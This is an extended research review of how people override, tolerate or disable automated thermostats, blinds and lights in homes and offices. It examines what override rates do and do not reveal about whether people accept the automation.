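Their own field test compared events with and without precooling, using one of the two thermostat brands in the test and no more than three control days a week. In July 2024 the team precooled homes by 3°F for an hour before events in the first week and did not precool in the second. In July 2025 they alternated between days with 2°F of precooling and days with none. The events raised the setpoint by 3°F in both years, for two hours in 2024 and three hours in 2025.

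On precooling days, fewer thermostats completed the event and opt-outs rose slightly. The pattern held across outdoor temperatures. Nearly all the opt-outs came after the precooling had ended and the setpoint had gone up, so people were not objecting to the cold.

Researchers from the University of California, Davis, interviewed nine participants and found a possible explanation. People with both brands of thermostat said they were more sensitive to the indoor temperature when an event followed precooling, and one mentioned a "larger than typical temperature swing". In a home usually kept at 74°F, an event that raises the setpoint by 3°F takes it to 77°F with or without precooling. But if the utility first cools the house to 72°F, the temperature rises by 5°F. People who react to the temperature itself should override less after precooling, or at least later, while people who react to the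 change should override more.

Nambiar and colleagues found the opposite in their trials. Precooling in Stockton and preheating in Cordova were both associated with fewer overrides. All five households in the Stockton apartments also used new ceiling fans, which may have made the warming after precooling easier to bear.

The much larger study by Sarran and colleagues provides some support for the idea that people react to change. *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) reports that the study linked overrides to rapidly changing indoor conditions and to the size of the precooling adjustment. But this is a correlation, and operators may precool more on days when they expect people to be uncomfortable anyway.

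These results don't settle whether precooling reduces overrides, so a utility can't yet assume that it will. The 2024 comparison in California could reflect other differences between the two weeks, such as people getting used to the events. Alternating the days, as in 2025, is a better design, but the field test was small, and Bourg and colleagues present their findings as a guide for larger studies.

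### Signals that the thermostats rejected

The same field test shows how easily a technical failure can look like a human refusal. In spring 2025, the team sent a new signal every hour to try to match the setpoint to hourly electricity prices. Participants received as many as seven notifications during one control period. Signal rejections were higher than in any other test, and no thermostat completed every signal on any test day.

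Bourg and colleagues blame notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction. That is plausible, but they also report that thermostats of this brand rejected signals only when they were not in cooling mode. The test took place in May, when some households may not have needed air conditioning yet, so the rejections could reflect mild weather, people switching the cooling off in irritation, or both. A trial that sent hourly and single signals on alternate days would help separate these explanations.

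Many of the thermostats that consistently rejected signals belonged to people who operated them by hand. One person with the other brand routinely switched the thermostat off when the house didn't need cooling, which blocked the utility's signal. None of the interviewees with that brand had seen the notifications in the app or on the device. These people weren't reacting to the utility's control, even though their thermostats blocked it.

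### Reasons other than temperature

The most direct way to find out why people act is to ask them at the time. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* reports a study of 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts in autumn 2023. The researchers sent participants a very short phone survey after they changed the thermostat and at random times when they were at home, asking what they had done in the past hour to affect their comfort, and why. They collected 528 surveys, of which 220 included a reason.

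| Reason given | Mentions in 220 surveys |
|---|---|
| Feeling too hot or too cold | 118 |
| Conditions outdoors | 36 |
| Another person | 19 |
| Routine | 18 |
| A practical task | 17 |
| Money | 1 |

(The table leaves out the less common categories, and a survey could count under several.)

About half of the reasons given in the survey involved something other than the person's own discomfort. The share for overrides alone may differ, because the answers also cover actions such as opening a window or changing clothes. The participants were volunteers in mild weather, and no utility was controlling their thermostats. The survey also can't show how often people feel uncomfortable and do nothing. In a randomised experiment in Ontario, Blonz et al. (2025) found that people didn't override often, even when they were uncomfortable.

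The single mention of money is less surprising given that nobody lost an incentive payment by adjusting the thermostat. Cost may also matter mainly as a reason to leave the thermostat alone, which a survey about actions would tend to miss.

Routine is harder to measure. Sharma estimated that about half of manual thermostat changes are routine, far more than the 18 mentions in the survey would suggest. The estimate counts a change as routine if it comes at an hour when that person often makes one. This can mistake discomfort for routine, for example when someone adjusts the thermostat at 5 p.m. every day because the living room overheats then. The method can also miss routine changes. When Sharma tested it on a simulated occupant whose reasons were known, it identified only 170 of 769. Surveys may undercount routine changes too, because people may say they were hot when they were mostly following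 a habit.

Noise can prompt people to act because it is a nuisance, as it was for the survey participant who wanted to hear a Zoom call, or because it reveals what the controller is doing. Nambiar and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which people noticed events from the sound of the equipment and from how warm or cool objects felt.

Other people in the home also influence overrides. One survey participant gave the reason for an action as just "Wife", and another expected others in the household to complain, so the person who overrides is not always the one who is uncomfortable. Children may make a household less willing to wait. One of the three Cordova households ranked the comfort of dependents as its second priority, and Nambiar and colleagues cite a Danish study in which households without dependents or pets were more flexible. But these findings compare different families, and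 no trial has isolated the effect of having children.

Many people also want control for its own sake. Before the trials, all five Stockton households and two of the three in Cordova ranked control over their heating or cooling second among their priorities, usually after comfort. Afterwards, six of the eight said being able to override would affect whether they joined a future program. These answers are evidence about what makes people willing to enrol, but they don't show that wanting control leads people to override. The participants said they had not felt controlled, and Nambiar and colleagues attribute this to the households' freedom to adjust the thermostat at any time. But the participants also said they couldn't tell when an event was under way, so they may have had little to object to.

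## Does leaving the controller alone mean accepting it?

Sometimes it does, but not overriding a controller is weak evidence of accepting it. Two Canadian experiments help separate acceptance from other explanations. In both, many people seem to have gone along with the controller without forming a view of it.

### Four explanations for a missing override

A household that leaves the thermostat alone may agree with the new setting, be out, not notice the change, or notice it and not bother to reverse it.

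People can miss a controller's adjustments by accident, like the Californians in the field test by Bourg and colleagues who had never seen their thermostat's notifications. Engineers can also hide the adjustments on purpose. *Load Flexibility Keeping Users in the Loop with Invisible Technologies* (2024) describes an aspiration to adjust household devices around the clock while keeping this "invisible" to consumers. If that works, people will rarely override, but the low rate will reflect how well the engineers hid the adjustments.

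Finally, people may notice the change, dislike it and still not bother to reverse it, because a degree or two isn't worth getting up for. From the outside this looks the same as agreement, but these people would override the controller if it took less effort.

The override rate is the share of homes with someone in, times the share of those households that notice, times the share of those that object, times the share of objectors that act. Very different values can give the same rate, as two invented programs show. In Program A, someone is in at 60% of homes, 70% of those households notice, 50% of those object, and 60% of the objectors act. The override rate is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 12.6%. In Program B, someone is in at 95% of homes, 95% of those households notice, only 14% of those object, and every objector acts. The override rate is again 12.6%.

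| Out of 1,000 homes | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is home | 400 | 50 |
| Someone is home but doesn't notice | 180 | 48 |
| Someone notices and doesn't object | 210 | 776 |
| Someone objects but does nothing | 84 | 0 |
| Someone overrides | 126 | 126 |

In Program A, people noticed and didn't mind in 24% of the 874 homes that leave the thermostat alone, compared with 89% in Program B. Both utilities would see the same override log. Logging more events would only give them a more precise estimate of the product of the four numbers. To find out how many people accept the control, researchers have to measure some of the four separately, or change one and see what happens to the rest.

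### The Ontario experiment

Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. on summer weekdays than at other times. In 2019, ecobee released a thermostat feature that raises the cooling setpoint during these expensive hours. The increase ranges from 1°F to 4°F, depending on a slider that the owner can set from 1 to 5. The slider starts at 4, and setting it to 1 turns the feature off. Unlike the demand response that utilities run, the feature works on every warm weekday and is meant to lower the household's own bill. But the people at home are in much the same position, since software changes their setpoint and they can change it back.

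*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment built around the release. On August 6, 2019, ecobee invited a randomly chosen group of thermostat owners to sign up for the software package that included the feature, and did not invite the others. Owners in both groups had agreed to share their data but didn't know they were in an experiment. The main analysis covers 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in invited homes.

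About 80% of the invited households signed up, but the feature also required their utility and price plan, which many people didn't provide. So it ran in only 367 invited homes, plus 5 whose owners had found it themselves.

Blonz and colleagues compared all the invited homes with all the uninvited ones, rather than the 367 homes with everyone else, because people who complete a long setup process may differ from those who don't. They then scaled up the difference to account for the homes where the feature wasn't running. During the expensive hours, setpoints in invited homes rose by an average of 0.398°F. The invitation had raised the share of homes with the feature running by about 24 percentage points, so the effect in those homes was about 0.398 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7°F (the published estimate is 1.68°F). By the same method, the feature cut the air conditioner's running time by 7.3 minutes an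 hour, an 88% reduction from the average of 8.25 minutes in uninvited homes.

This calculation assumes that the invitation affected homes only through the price feature. But 701 invited households signed up for the package without activating that feature, and the package has other functions, including one that relaxes the setpoint when the motion sensor detects nobody. If these functions also saved energy, the 88% figure is too high. They probably account for little of that figure, because setpoints changed only during the expensive hours.

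### Who was uncomfortable in Ontario

Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the indoor temperature and the household's usual setpoint for that hour and day of the week. They took the usual setpoints from July, before the invitations. The researchers counted discomfort as zero for any hour when the motion sensors detected nobody. They also divided the homes into three equal groups by how much daytime movement the sensors detected in July.

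In the group most often at home, the feature raised discomfort by about 0.6°F during the expensive hours. In the other two groups, it had no detectable effect on discomfort, although their air conditioners also ran 6 to 9 minutes less per hour. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because their measure counts no discomfort when a house is empty.

Being away therefore explains many of the cases in which people didn't override the thermostat. Georgia Tech (2024), one researcher's university, told the public that people with these thermostats are "willing to sacrifice comfort and control" to save energy. Two-thirds of the households gave up no measurable comfort, so their behavior can't show whether they would be willing to.

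Even households that were often home had little to notice. The setpoint went up at 11 a.m., but houses took about three hours on average to warm enough to cause discomfort. Many people may also not have felt an average gap of only 0.6°F.

### How often Ontario households overrode

The researchers counted an override when someone lowered the setpoint by hand between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. and no manual hold was in place at 10 a.m. They report overrides on about 5% of household-days. The rate was 2.8% on days when the outdoor temperature stayed at or below 70°F and more than 6% on days when it passed 80°F.

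An override cancelled the feature's effect while it lasted. In hours without an override, the feature kept setpoints 1.7°F higher than they would have been without it. In hours with one, the difference was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The feature cut running time by 7.3 minutes an hour when there was no override and by 0.8 minutes when there was one, though the second estimate is very imprecise. The feature saved energy overall because hours with an override were uncommon.

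The table that Blonz and colleagues cite for the 5% figure covers the period before the invitations went out, when people could only have been overriding their own schedules. The figure is therefore best understood as the rate at which these households ordinarily adjusted their thermostats, and it isn't comparable with the 10% to 25% of households that override a utility's event. Blonz and colleagues don't report whether the feature made overrides more frequent.

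Blonz (2021) listed running time and discomfort, not overrides, as the primary outcomes in the trial's public registration, *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Pricing*. The registration dates from two years after the experiment began.

### Was it inertia?

Blonz and colleagues argue that their results reflect more than default bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. They point out that 1,649 of the 2,133 households (77%) overrode the controller at some point, so overriding can't have been too much trouble. The gap between the actual and preferred temperature also rose quickly just before people overrode, which suggests they were responding to discomfort. On this view, households that didn't override were generally comfortable enough, or thought saving 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day was worth a slightly warmer house.

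In an online appendix, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2024) also report the first and last slider settings of 1,151 thermostats, using data that end in late January 2020. By then, 72% were on the setting they had started with. Another 7% (76 thermostats) had moved to the lowest setting, which disabled the feature, and 100 more had been on that setting at both the start and the end. Among the 318 owners who changed the slider, 55% chose less automation and 45% chose more. If people had been putting up with a feature they disliked, we might expect a larger share of these changes to be toward less automation.

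This evidence rules out the most extreme kind of inertia, in which nobody touches the thermostat at all, but it is weaker against milder kinds. If every household had a 5% chance of overriding on any given weekday, about 96% would have overridden at least once over the 60 or so weekdays in one July-to-September season. The data covered two such seasons, yet 23% of households never did. Some were probably out during the day. Others may be people who don't adjust thermostats, and the lack of an override from them is almost no evidence of whether they accept the feature.

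The slider data allow a rough test of how much the starting value mattered. Of the 1,151 thermostats, 664 started at the default of 4, and 69% of those were still there at the end. Of the 487 that started on another setting, 77% were still at their starting setting. People who had accepted the default were somewhat more likely to change it than people who had picked a setting. That counts in favor of Blonz and colleagues, because it means people weren't especially likely to stay at the default. But people who choose a setting have more reason to be happy with it, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. A better test would assign different starting values at random. If most households stayed at whatever value they were assigned, we would know that staying is weak evidence of what people want. That result seems quite possible, given how many households never change a thermostat's factory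 settings.

Cooling had also mostly ended by early October, so almost nobody had a warm afternoon to object to in the last four months. The price feature had run in only 372 of the homes in the main analysis, so many of the 1,151 owners had probably never experienced it. If all 76 who disabled it came from those 372 homes, about 20% of the people who had tried it would have rejected it. The true share is probably lower, but 7% can't be taken as the rejection rate among people who lived with the feature.

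Blonz and colleagues also estimate how much money people accept for being uncomfortable. For households often at home, the estimate is 37 to 57 Canadian cents a day per degree. This shows what households were willing to accept only if they knew they were making a trade. For anyone who hadn't noticed the warmth, or didn't know what had caused it, the estimate only describes what happened.

### The same devices with and without automation

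In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of effort directly. They worked with a large Canadian utility and about 1,000 households from February 2022 to June 2023. Three groups earned rewards for using less electricity during three-hour events, and two comparison groups had no events.

In the automated group, the utility turned down electric baseboard heating, switched off water heaters and delayed car charging. These households could opt out of a whole event beforehand by pressing a button in an app. Once the event had started, they could opt out one device at a time, through the app or at the device. Households in the app group had the same equipment but had to turn the devices down themselves. The manual group had no remote controls from the utility and had to go around the house turning devices down.

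Each household had its own random schedule of three or four events a month, so the researchers could compare a household in an event with others that had none at the same time. All three groups received notifications 21 hours and 2 hours before each event and were offered the same rewards, usually $1 to $3 (Canadian) per event for cutting use by 10% to 50%.

| Group | If the household did nothing | Joined, out of those invited | Electricity use during events |
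|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | The utility reduced use | 177 of 423 (42%) | −26.3% |
| App | Devices ran as usual | 184 of 382 (48%) | −4.8% |
| Manual | Devices ran as usual | 242 of 409 (59%) | −5.3% |

The automated homes cut their use about five times as much as the others. The group that could control its devices from a phone app did no better on average than the manual group. In the automated group, 80% of households individually showed a statistically clear reduction. Only about 20% did in the other two groups, so a small number of diligent households produced much of the average reduction in those groups.

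The automated group opted out in only 4% of cases, counting each connected device in each event as one case. But leaving a device alone doesn't necessarily mean accepting the control. If it did, that would mean the automated group wanted to cut their use and the app group mostly didn't. The two groups are unlikely to have had such different preferences, because the researchers had assigned the offers at random and the households that joined each group were similar in most measured respects. More plausibly, many households would have gone along with either arrangement.

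Opting out took little effort, but so did taking part through the app. Households in the app group could turn off a water heater or car charger with two taps, though they couldn't schedule this in advance and had to remember to turn the device back on. Most still didn't do it regularly. If two taps were enough to keep people from earning a reward, having to press a button could also keep people from opting out of an event they mildly disliked.

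Two other results suggest that many households weren't weighing up each event. On some evenings, the utility paid $6 instead of $3 for a 50% cut in use, but no group responded detectably more. On event days when nobody in the household opened the app, the automated group still cut its use by 22% on average, compared with 25% on days when somebody did. For the other two groups, the corresponding figures were 2% and about 6%. Some people who didn't open the app will have read the notification on their phone's screen, so they may have known about the event, but the automated cuts evidently didn't depend on their attention.

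### What the 4% leaves out

The opt-out rate covers all the connected devices, but people notice changes to some devices more than others. Thermostats accounted for 90% of the opt-outs. If half of the connected devices were thermostats (the actual share isn't reported), the opt-out rate would be 7.2% for thermostats and 0.8% for everything else. A tank of hot water stays warm for hours after the heater switches off, and a car parked overnight can charge later, so people were less likely to notice these changes and had less reason to object. The average over all devices therefore overstates how willing people were to tolerate a cold room.

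The rate per household would also be higher than 4% if different opt-outs involved different devices in the same home. A family that opts out one of its four connected devices has overridden the utility, but only one of those four devices counts as an opt-out in the device rate.

Enrollment is better evidence of acceptance, because households had to decide to join. Of those invited to the automated program, which would control their devices, 42% agreed and completed the installation. The figure for the app program was slightly higher, at 48%, but the difference could be due to chance. So giving the utility control put off few people who would have accepted the same equipment without it. Still, agreeing to join a program isn't the same as agreeing with everything it later does.

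Bailey and colleagues also surveyed the participants at the end, and about 70% responded. People who said events were always worth their time cut their use by about 15 percentage points more than people who said they never were, after allowing for income, appliances and which program they were in. Households with higher incomes cut less. The researchers take this as further evidence that time and effort matter, though people who had saved a lot may have been more likely to say afterwards that the events were worth their time.

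### Homes where people overrode every day

The effort of overriding doesn't always stop people. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in California in which households overrode their thermostats very often. Between July 2012 and February 2013, the researchers recruited 1,385 households in public places such as malls and festivals. They offered a randomly chosen half a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and 73% of that half ended up with one. The thermostat followed a schedule that the household set, and people could change the temperature from a phone.

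Engineering models had predicted that thermostats of this kind would cut the households' electricity use by 1.3% and their gas use by 4.0%. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.7%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Overrides may explain this. In logs from 372 of the homes, the average schedule followed official advice on saving energy, but households overrode their schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. The savings did appear among households that chose efficient settings and kept to them. Brandon and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, because those households may have differed from the rest in other ways.

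Much of the gap between 1.7 overrides a day in California and overrides on 5% of days in Ontario comes from how overrides were counted. The Californian figure includes heating and cooling changes at any hour, while the Ontario figure covers six hours on summer weekdays and counts a day only once. But six hours is a quarter of the day, and a quarter of 1.7 is still about eight times the Ontario rate, so differences in the households, thermostats or climate must have mattered too.

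The Californian households show that people will use a control often when it is convenient and they care about the result, so a low override rate elsewhere can't be explained by a general reluctance to touch thermostats. They also show that a setting people leave in place may not reflect what they accept in practice. Their schedules alone would have suggested that they were content with economical temperatures. The same caution applies to the 72% of Ontario owners who kept their slider setting, and their override records are a better guide than the slider.

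Overriding doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the controller, either. The Californians were mostly changing a schedule they had set themselves, and they could have turned it off. Some may have liked having a schedule for ordinary days and an easy way to depart from it on others.

### What a low override rate can show

The override rate helps a utility estimate how much power it can save, whatever people's reasons are, because the air conditioner stays off whether the family is content or away from home. Once the utility has subtracted routine adjustments, the rate also gives a rough minimum for how many people objected, but not a maximum.

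A low override rate is good evidence of acceptance if researchers also know that people were home, knew about the change and could easily reverse it. Motion sensors can help show whether people were home, and short surveys during an event can help show whether they knew about the change. It is harder to find out by asking whether overriding was easy enough, so researchers could make it easier for a random half of the homes, such as by adding a one-tap button to the notification. If those homes overrode twice as often as the other homes, effort had been holding many people back, whereas similar rates would mean that few people had been putting up with a change they disliked.

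The override rate is least useful for predicting what people would do if the controller made a serious mistake. Suppose that Programs A and B both make a mistake that everyone who notices it objects to, and that the other three numbers stay the same. About 25% of homes in Program A would override (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.60), compared with 90% in Program B. A real mistake might be easier to notice and worth more trouble to correct, so the figure for Program A could well be higher than 25%. But nobody could tell from the ordinary rate of 12.6% which program had people ready to step in. An AI company has the same problem if it measures how often users reject an AI agent's requests, since some users may be approving them out of habit.

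## What do office workers do with automatic blinds, lights and heating?

Office workers often override automatic blinds, and if the system has an off switch, many turn it off for good. Where they have no working controls, they cover air vents, take out light bulbs and bring in their own lamps. Disabling is much more common here than in the thermostat studies, probably because an office system acts every working day and can resume automatic control soon after an override.

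### How automatic blinds and lights decide

Automatic blinds usually close when a sensor on the roof or façade measures sunlight above a set threshold. *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system in an open-plan office in Vittorio Veneto, Italy. Its blinds closed when the sun was in the occupants' field of view and the sensor measured more than 250 watts per square metre. The system waited 15 minutes before acting, so that passing clouds didn't keep the blinds moving. If someone overrode it, automatic control stopped for 30 minutes and then resumed.

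In that office, the sun was in view from about noon to 4:30 p.m. On a clear day, a person who wanted the blinds open all afternoon would have had to override them six times, or nine if the 15-minute wait didn't restart after each pause. In a utility's thermostat event, one override is usually enough.

Automatic lights typically use motion detectors and a timer that switches them off when nobody has moved for a while. Some also dim when there is enough daylight. In a shared office, lights that go on and off as colleagues come and go can be unpleasant and distracting, according to *Smart strategy can save open-plan offices up to 25 percent of energy* (2019). It reports that Christel de Bakker developed settings that cut lighting energy by more than 25% without making people less comfortable.

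Controllers can also apply their rules badly. In a German doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing Automated Shading Systems in Office Buildings by Exploring Occupant Behaviour*, Derbas (2024) tested two commercial blind controllers and found that their accuracy was limited, possibly because of cost or the position of the sensors. Some people who override a controller may therefore be correcting a bad reading rather than objecting to the rule.

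### Forty Dutch offices

The clearest evidence that office workers disable automation comes from the Dutch study mentioned earlier. In most of the 40 offices, people had permanently switched off the automatic mode of their exterior blinds. Over five months, Meerbeek and colleagues recorded 3,433 blind adjustments, an average of 0.86 per office per day. People made 73.6% of them, and the automatic system made the rest.

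The 73.6% figure includes every adjustment in offices where the automatic mode was already off, so it is not an override rate.

Disabling the automatic mode can also make an override rate misleading. Suppose the blinds in each of ten offices make one automatic movement a day, and people in six of the offices reverse half of theirs. The override rate is 30% of movements. If those six offices then turn the automatic mode off, the rate falls to zero, and a building manager who tracked only overrides would wrongly conclude that people had come to like the system better.

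The weather explained only a small part of how people used their blinds. The strongest correlation that Meerbeek and colleagues report is 0.354, between the duration of sunshine and how often people lowered their blinds. Squaring it suggests that sunshine accounts for about 13% of the variation. They also identified four types of user, with different reasons for moving the blinds.

Three of the four types controlled their blinds manually. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues, 2014) used the field data to simulate how much energy each type would need for heating and cooling. In the simulation, users who kept the automatic mode needed about a third as much energy as manual users. The published figures are in watts per day, which is not a unit of energy, so the ratio is more useful than the figures. A disabled blind can go on wasting energy for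 months, whereas a thermostat override loses the utility a few hours of savings.

People who used the automatic mode also rated their comfort slightly higher than manual users did. Turning the automation off may have reduced people's comfort, but they chose their own mode, and those with the worst glare or the least suitable blinds may have been the most likely to turn it off.

De la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues suggest in *Interface design for lighting and shading controls* that being able to override automatic blinds may not be enough if people find the automation inconvenient, hard to understand or at odds with what they want. Turning the automation off once is also less work than overriding it every sunny afternoon.

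### Comparing manual and automatic blinds

Eleven of the 14 people who worked in the Italian office also volunteered for an experiment. From October to December 2020, they had automatic blinds with an override for 17 days, manual blinds for the next 17, and then the automatic blinds again for 17 more. They adjusted the blinds on touchscreens near their desks, pressed a button when they felt uncomfortable, and regularly answered questions about their satisfaction.

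The office workers were generally more satisfied when the blinds were automatic. At the desks nearest the glass, the temperature was above 27°C for 73 hours in the manual period, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the two automatic periods. People with manual blinds tended to wait until the glare or heat bothered them, while the automatic system could act beforehand.

More surprisingly, people were also more satisfied with their personal control when the blinds were automatic. Their ratings of control rose and fell with their ratings of temperature and daylight, so they may have judged their control partly by how comfortable the room was. If so, a survey of perceived control doesn't reliably measure whether people could step in when something went wrong.

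With the automation, people also complained more about daylight and the view, especially those sitting 8.5 to 10 metres from the windows. It isn't clear how much of the view they lost, because the published table and text are inconsistent about how long the blinds were fully open. Volunteers found the system too slow and liked it better when it opened the blinds than when it closed them.

The study was small. Because of pandemic rotas, different volunteers were in the office each week, and the weather also changed between periods. Two of the four authors worked for Permasteelisa, a façade company. The experiment also doesn't show whether these workers would have disabled the automation, as the Dutch workers did, because the only override that Luna-Navarro and colleagues describe lasted half an hour.

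The occupants of the Italian office adjusted the blinds only two or three times a day in total, most often in the manual period. The pattern was reversed in Cambridge, England, where Luna-Navarro, Gaetani and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of occupant behaviour on the energy performance of single office*, had eight volunteers each spend one day with manual blinds and one with automatic blinds, in random order. Altogether, the volunteers adjusted the automatic blinds 25 times and the manual ones 13 times. Half of the overrides raised the blinds and half lowered them, so people weren't only correcting a system that shut out the sun too readily.

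That is about three overrides per person per day, as many adjustments as the whole Italian office made. The Cambridge volunteers may have been freer to do as they liked because they had the room to themselves. But they also sat closer to the window, had a switch within reach, and had blinds that went up and down, while the Italian blinds only tilted.

The overrides in Cambridge also affected energy use. A simulation without overrides had predicted that heating, cooling and ventilation would use 4.84 kilowatt-hours a day with automatic blinds, but the measured figure was 5.33. The test ran for eight days, which is too short to tell whether the gap would last.

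People seem to object more to automation when they can't override it. *Our Inherent Desire for Control* (2017) compared two prototype offices, one where people could operate the window and shading and one that was fully automated. Occupants were more satisfied with the manual office. Losing control also appeared to make them more conscious of conditions in the room, which might make a fully automated office feel worse than expected from its temperature and light.

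### Designing blinds that people override less

Overrides of automatic blinds can be very frequent, reaching 88% in a 2003 study cited by Luna-Navarro and colleagues. Derbas looked for ways to reduce them by surveying how designers had set up automatic shading in 19 cases, then testing six scenarios in a full-size test room, and finally monitoring an office building in Luxembourg.

In the test room, people rarely overrode blinds that could stop partway, used an acceptable range of sunlight thresholds, and left them a reasonable amount of control at their desks. A partly lowered blind can reduce glare without blocking the whole view, so people have less reason to reverse it. The Luxembourg offices had both internal and external shading, and people there adjusted it relatively rarely, possibly because they could reduce glare with one layer and leave the other alone. However, the building had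 no comparison group with a single layer.

Derbas calls a shading system with few overrides "robust", which makes sense for predicting energy use. In the Luxembourg questionnaire, people reported making few adjustments, which matches the logs, so the count is probably right. But a low override rate is as hard to interpret in an office as in a home.

### Controls that are hidden, blocked or seem to do nothing

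Surveys of eleven British office buildings in the early 1990s found that people often couldn't make good use of the controls they had. In one building, the light switches were under the desks, and the lamps took a long time to come back on. The building's managers abandoned the automatic switch-off, except late at night, because it was too hard to override.

In another building, a wind sensor retracted all the external blinds at once, including those on the sheltered sides. The blinds were unavailable 5% to 10% of the time, and many people complained. Occupants also disliked blinds that came down when they were enjoying the sun. They tended to put up with discomfort for a while and then want a quick response. When they acted, they used whichever control was easiest to reach, so a room could end up with the blinds down and the lights on in the middle of the day.

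*Usability and comfort in Canadian offices* (Ouf, Tamas and O'Brien, 2019) found similar problems in interviews with 170 employees in 23 buildings on a university campus in the summer of 2018. The employees rated their ability to adjust the thermostat at 1.7 out of 5, and many felt that changing it had no effect on the temperature. Some of these thermostats may have worked slowly, since people also complained about slow responses. But a person who can't tell whether an override has worked may keep turning the dial or give up.

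Among the Canadian respondents, 88% said their lighting, heating, cooling and ventilation were somewhat or too automated. The same share wanted more manual control, and nobody wanted more automation. These answers don't necessarily conflict with the Italian results, because the Italians were judging automatic blinds they could override from their desks, while many of the Canadians had controls that seemed useless.

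People who felt more in control tended to be more comfortable (a moderate correlation of 0.38). This doesn't show that control made them comfortable, because people in a pleasant office may feel in control simply because they seldom need to change anything. Ouf and colleagues also found that many complaints were really about faults such as dusty air, which a better thermostat wouldn't fix.

Two of the Canadians had covered air vents with cheesecloth to catch dust, others had removed bulbs from lights they couldn't dim, and one had covered a fluorescent light with paper, creating a fire hazard. A building's control system wouldn't record any of this as an override, so its logs would understate how often people changed what it was doing.

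Furniture can also block blind controls. *Understanding controls, behaviors and satisfaction in the daylit perimeter office* reports that more than half of the 35 respondents in one building had obstructed blind controls. Nearly 60% of those people had rearranged their offices to reach them. Some of the others presumably wanted to move their blinds too.

Other controls are easy to reach but hard to understand. Van Someren, Beaman and Shao (2017), in *Users’ experiences of lighting controls*, interviewed nine staff at the University of Reading, England. Some classroom switches looked like ordinary on-off switches but also dimmed the lights when held down, which one person had discovered by accident. People found the switches in the chemistry lecture theatres easier to use because the buttons were labelled with their functions and lit up when pressed. Seven of the nine were researchers in the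 built environment, so lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason they had trouble.

Van Someren and colleagues also cite a survey in which 72% of office workers didn't know how to find the keys under the sliding cover of their lighting remote control. In Reading, all but one of the interviewees preferred their own lamps to the ceiling lights in their offices. One interviewee rarely adjusted the office blinds but said having them there added to a feeling of being in control, of "overriding the decisions that were taken by some faceless building services engineer".

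### What makes an override usable

De la Barra and colleagues tested controls for lights and a roller shade in a small laboratory office in the Netherlands. Each of the 20 participants tried six setups in random order.

| Setup | Device | Position | Information shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches | Wall by the door | None |
| 2 | Switches | Desk | None |
| 3 | Switches | Lights by the door, shade by the window | None |
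| 4 | Tablet | Desk | None |
| 5 | Tablet | Desk | Current state of lights and shade |
| 6 | Tablet | Desk | Current state, and when the task was complete |

Participants set the lights to 50% and the shade to halfway, then sat down to work at a computer. The system changed both settings by itself, and the participants had to change them back. They then rated the controls.

Participants gave the highest overall ratings to the two tablet setups that showed the current state, and the lowest to the wall switches. Moving the switches to the desk made them easier to reach, and replacing them with a tablet made the controls easier to use. Showing the current state helped further, but telling people as well when they had completed the task made no clear difference. Of the three things participants rated, ease of reach best predicted their overall satisfaction, followed by ease of use and then information.

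These results cover only part of what an override requires. The researchers told participants to restore the settings, so participants didn't have to notice a problem or decide whether to act. The researchers also relied on ratings and didn't systematically record how long people took or how many mistakes they made. All the participants were between 23 and 40 and worked in technical fields, so a touchscreen may have suited them better than it would suit other people.

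The test found no clear sign that more information would make people more willing to accept automation. But it measured only what people said they would accept, and de la Barra and colleagues recommend measuring overrides in future tests. In the Cambridge study, Luna-Navarro and colleagues told the volunteers that the blinds were meant to save energy. They cited *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that people accept automation more readily when they know the reasoning behind it. The volunteers still overrode the blinds about three times a day each. All of them had heard the explanation, so the study can't show whether they would have overridden the blinds more often without it.

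If information reduced overrides because people understood the blinds better and agreed with their adjustments more often, that would be a good result. It would be worse if people merely trusted the blinds more, including when the blinds were wrong. An experiment could check this by programming the blinds to make some mistakes and seeing whether people with the information still corrected them.

### Shared rooms and building managers

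Sharing an office changes where people want the controls. In the laboratory test, 56% of participants preferred a control on the desk when they imagined having an office to themselves. For a shared office, the wall was the most popular position, at 44%, and only 39% chose the same position for both. Everyone can use a wall control, but they have to do it in front of their colleagues. De la Barra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in shared offices avoided wall controls to prevent conflict. Their own participants only imagined sharing a room, so the earlier finding may be a better guide to what people do.

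In an open-plan office, one person's override affects everybody nearby. The British surveys found that glare at a single desk could bring blinds down and turn lights on across a large area. Opening windows on one side of a building could cause draughts on the other, and some people stopped using the controls because they couldn't agree. A worker who leaves the blinds alone may therefore be unhappy with them but unwilling to annoy a colleague. Families disagree about the temperature too, but most of the home studies measured whole households, so they can't show how often disagreement stops somebody from overriding.

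Many office workers also depend on a building manager. In one of the British buildings, people could phone the managers and expect a suitable response, which seemed to work as well as having their own controls. In other buildings, the people in charge of the controls didn't understand them well or had no reason to save energy. Managers sometimes handled a one-off request by overriding a time clock completely and then forgot to restore it, so the clock stayed disabled and the equipment kept running when nobody needed it.

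The incentives to disable automation also differ between homes and offices. A household that leaves a utility program may lose a payment, and it avoids interruptions on only a few days each summer. An office worker who disables automatic blinds avoids an annoyance that could return on any bright day, and usually somebody else pays the energy bill. This may explain why so many of the Dutch workers turned the automation off permanently, but no study here compared the same people at home and at work.

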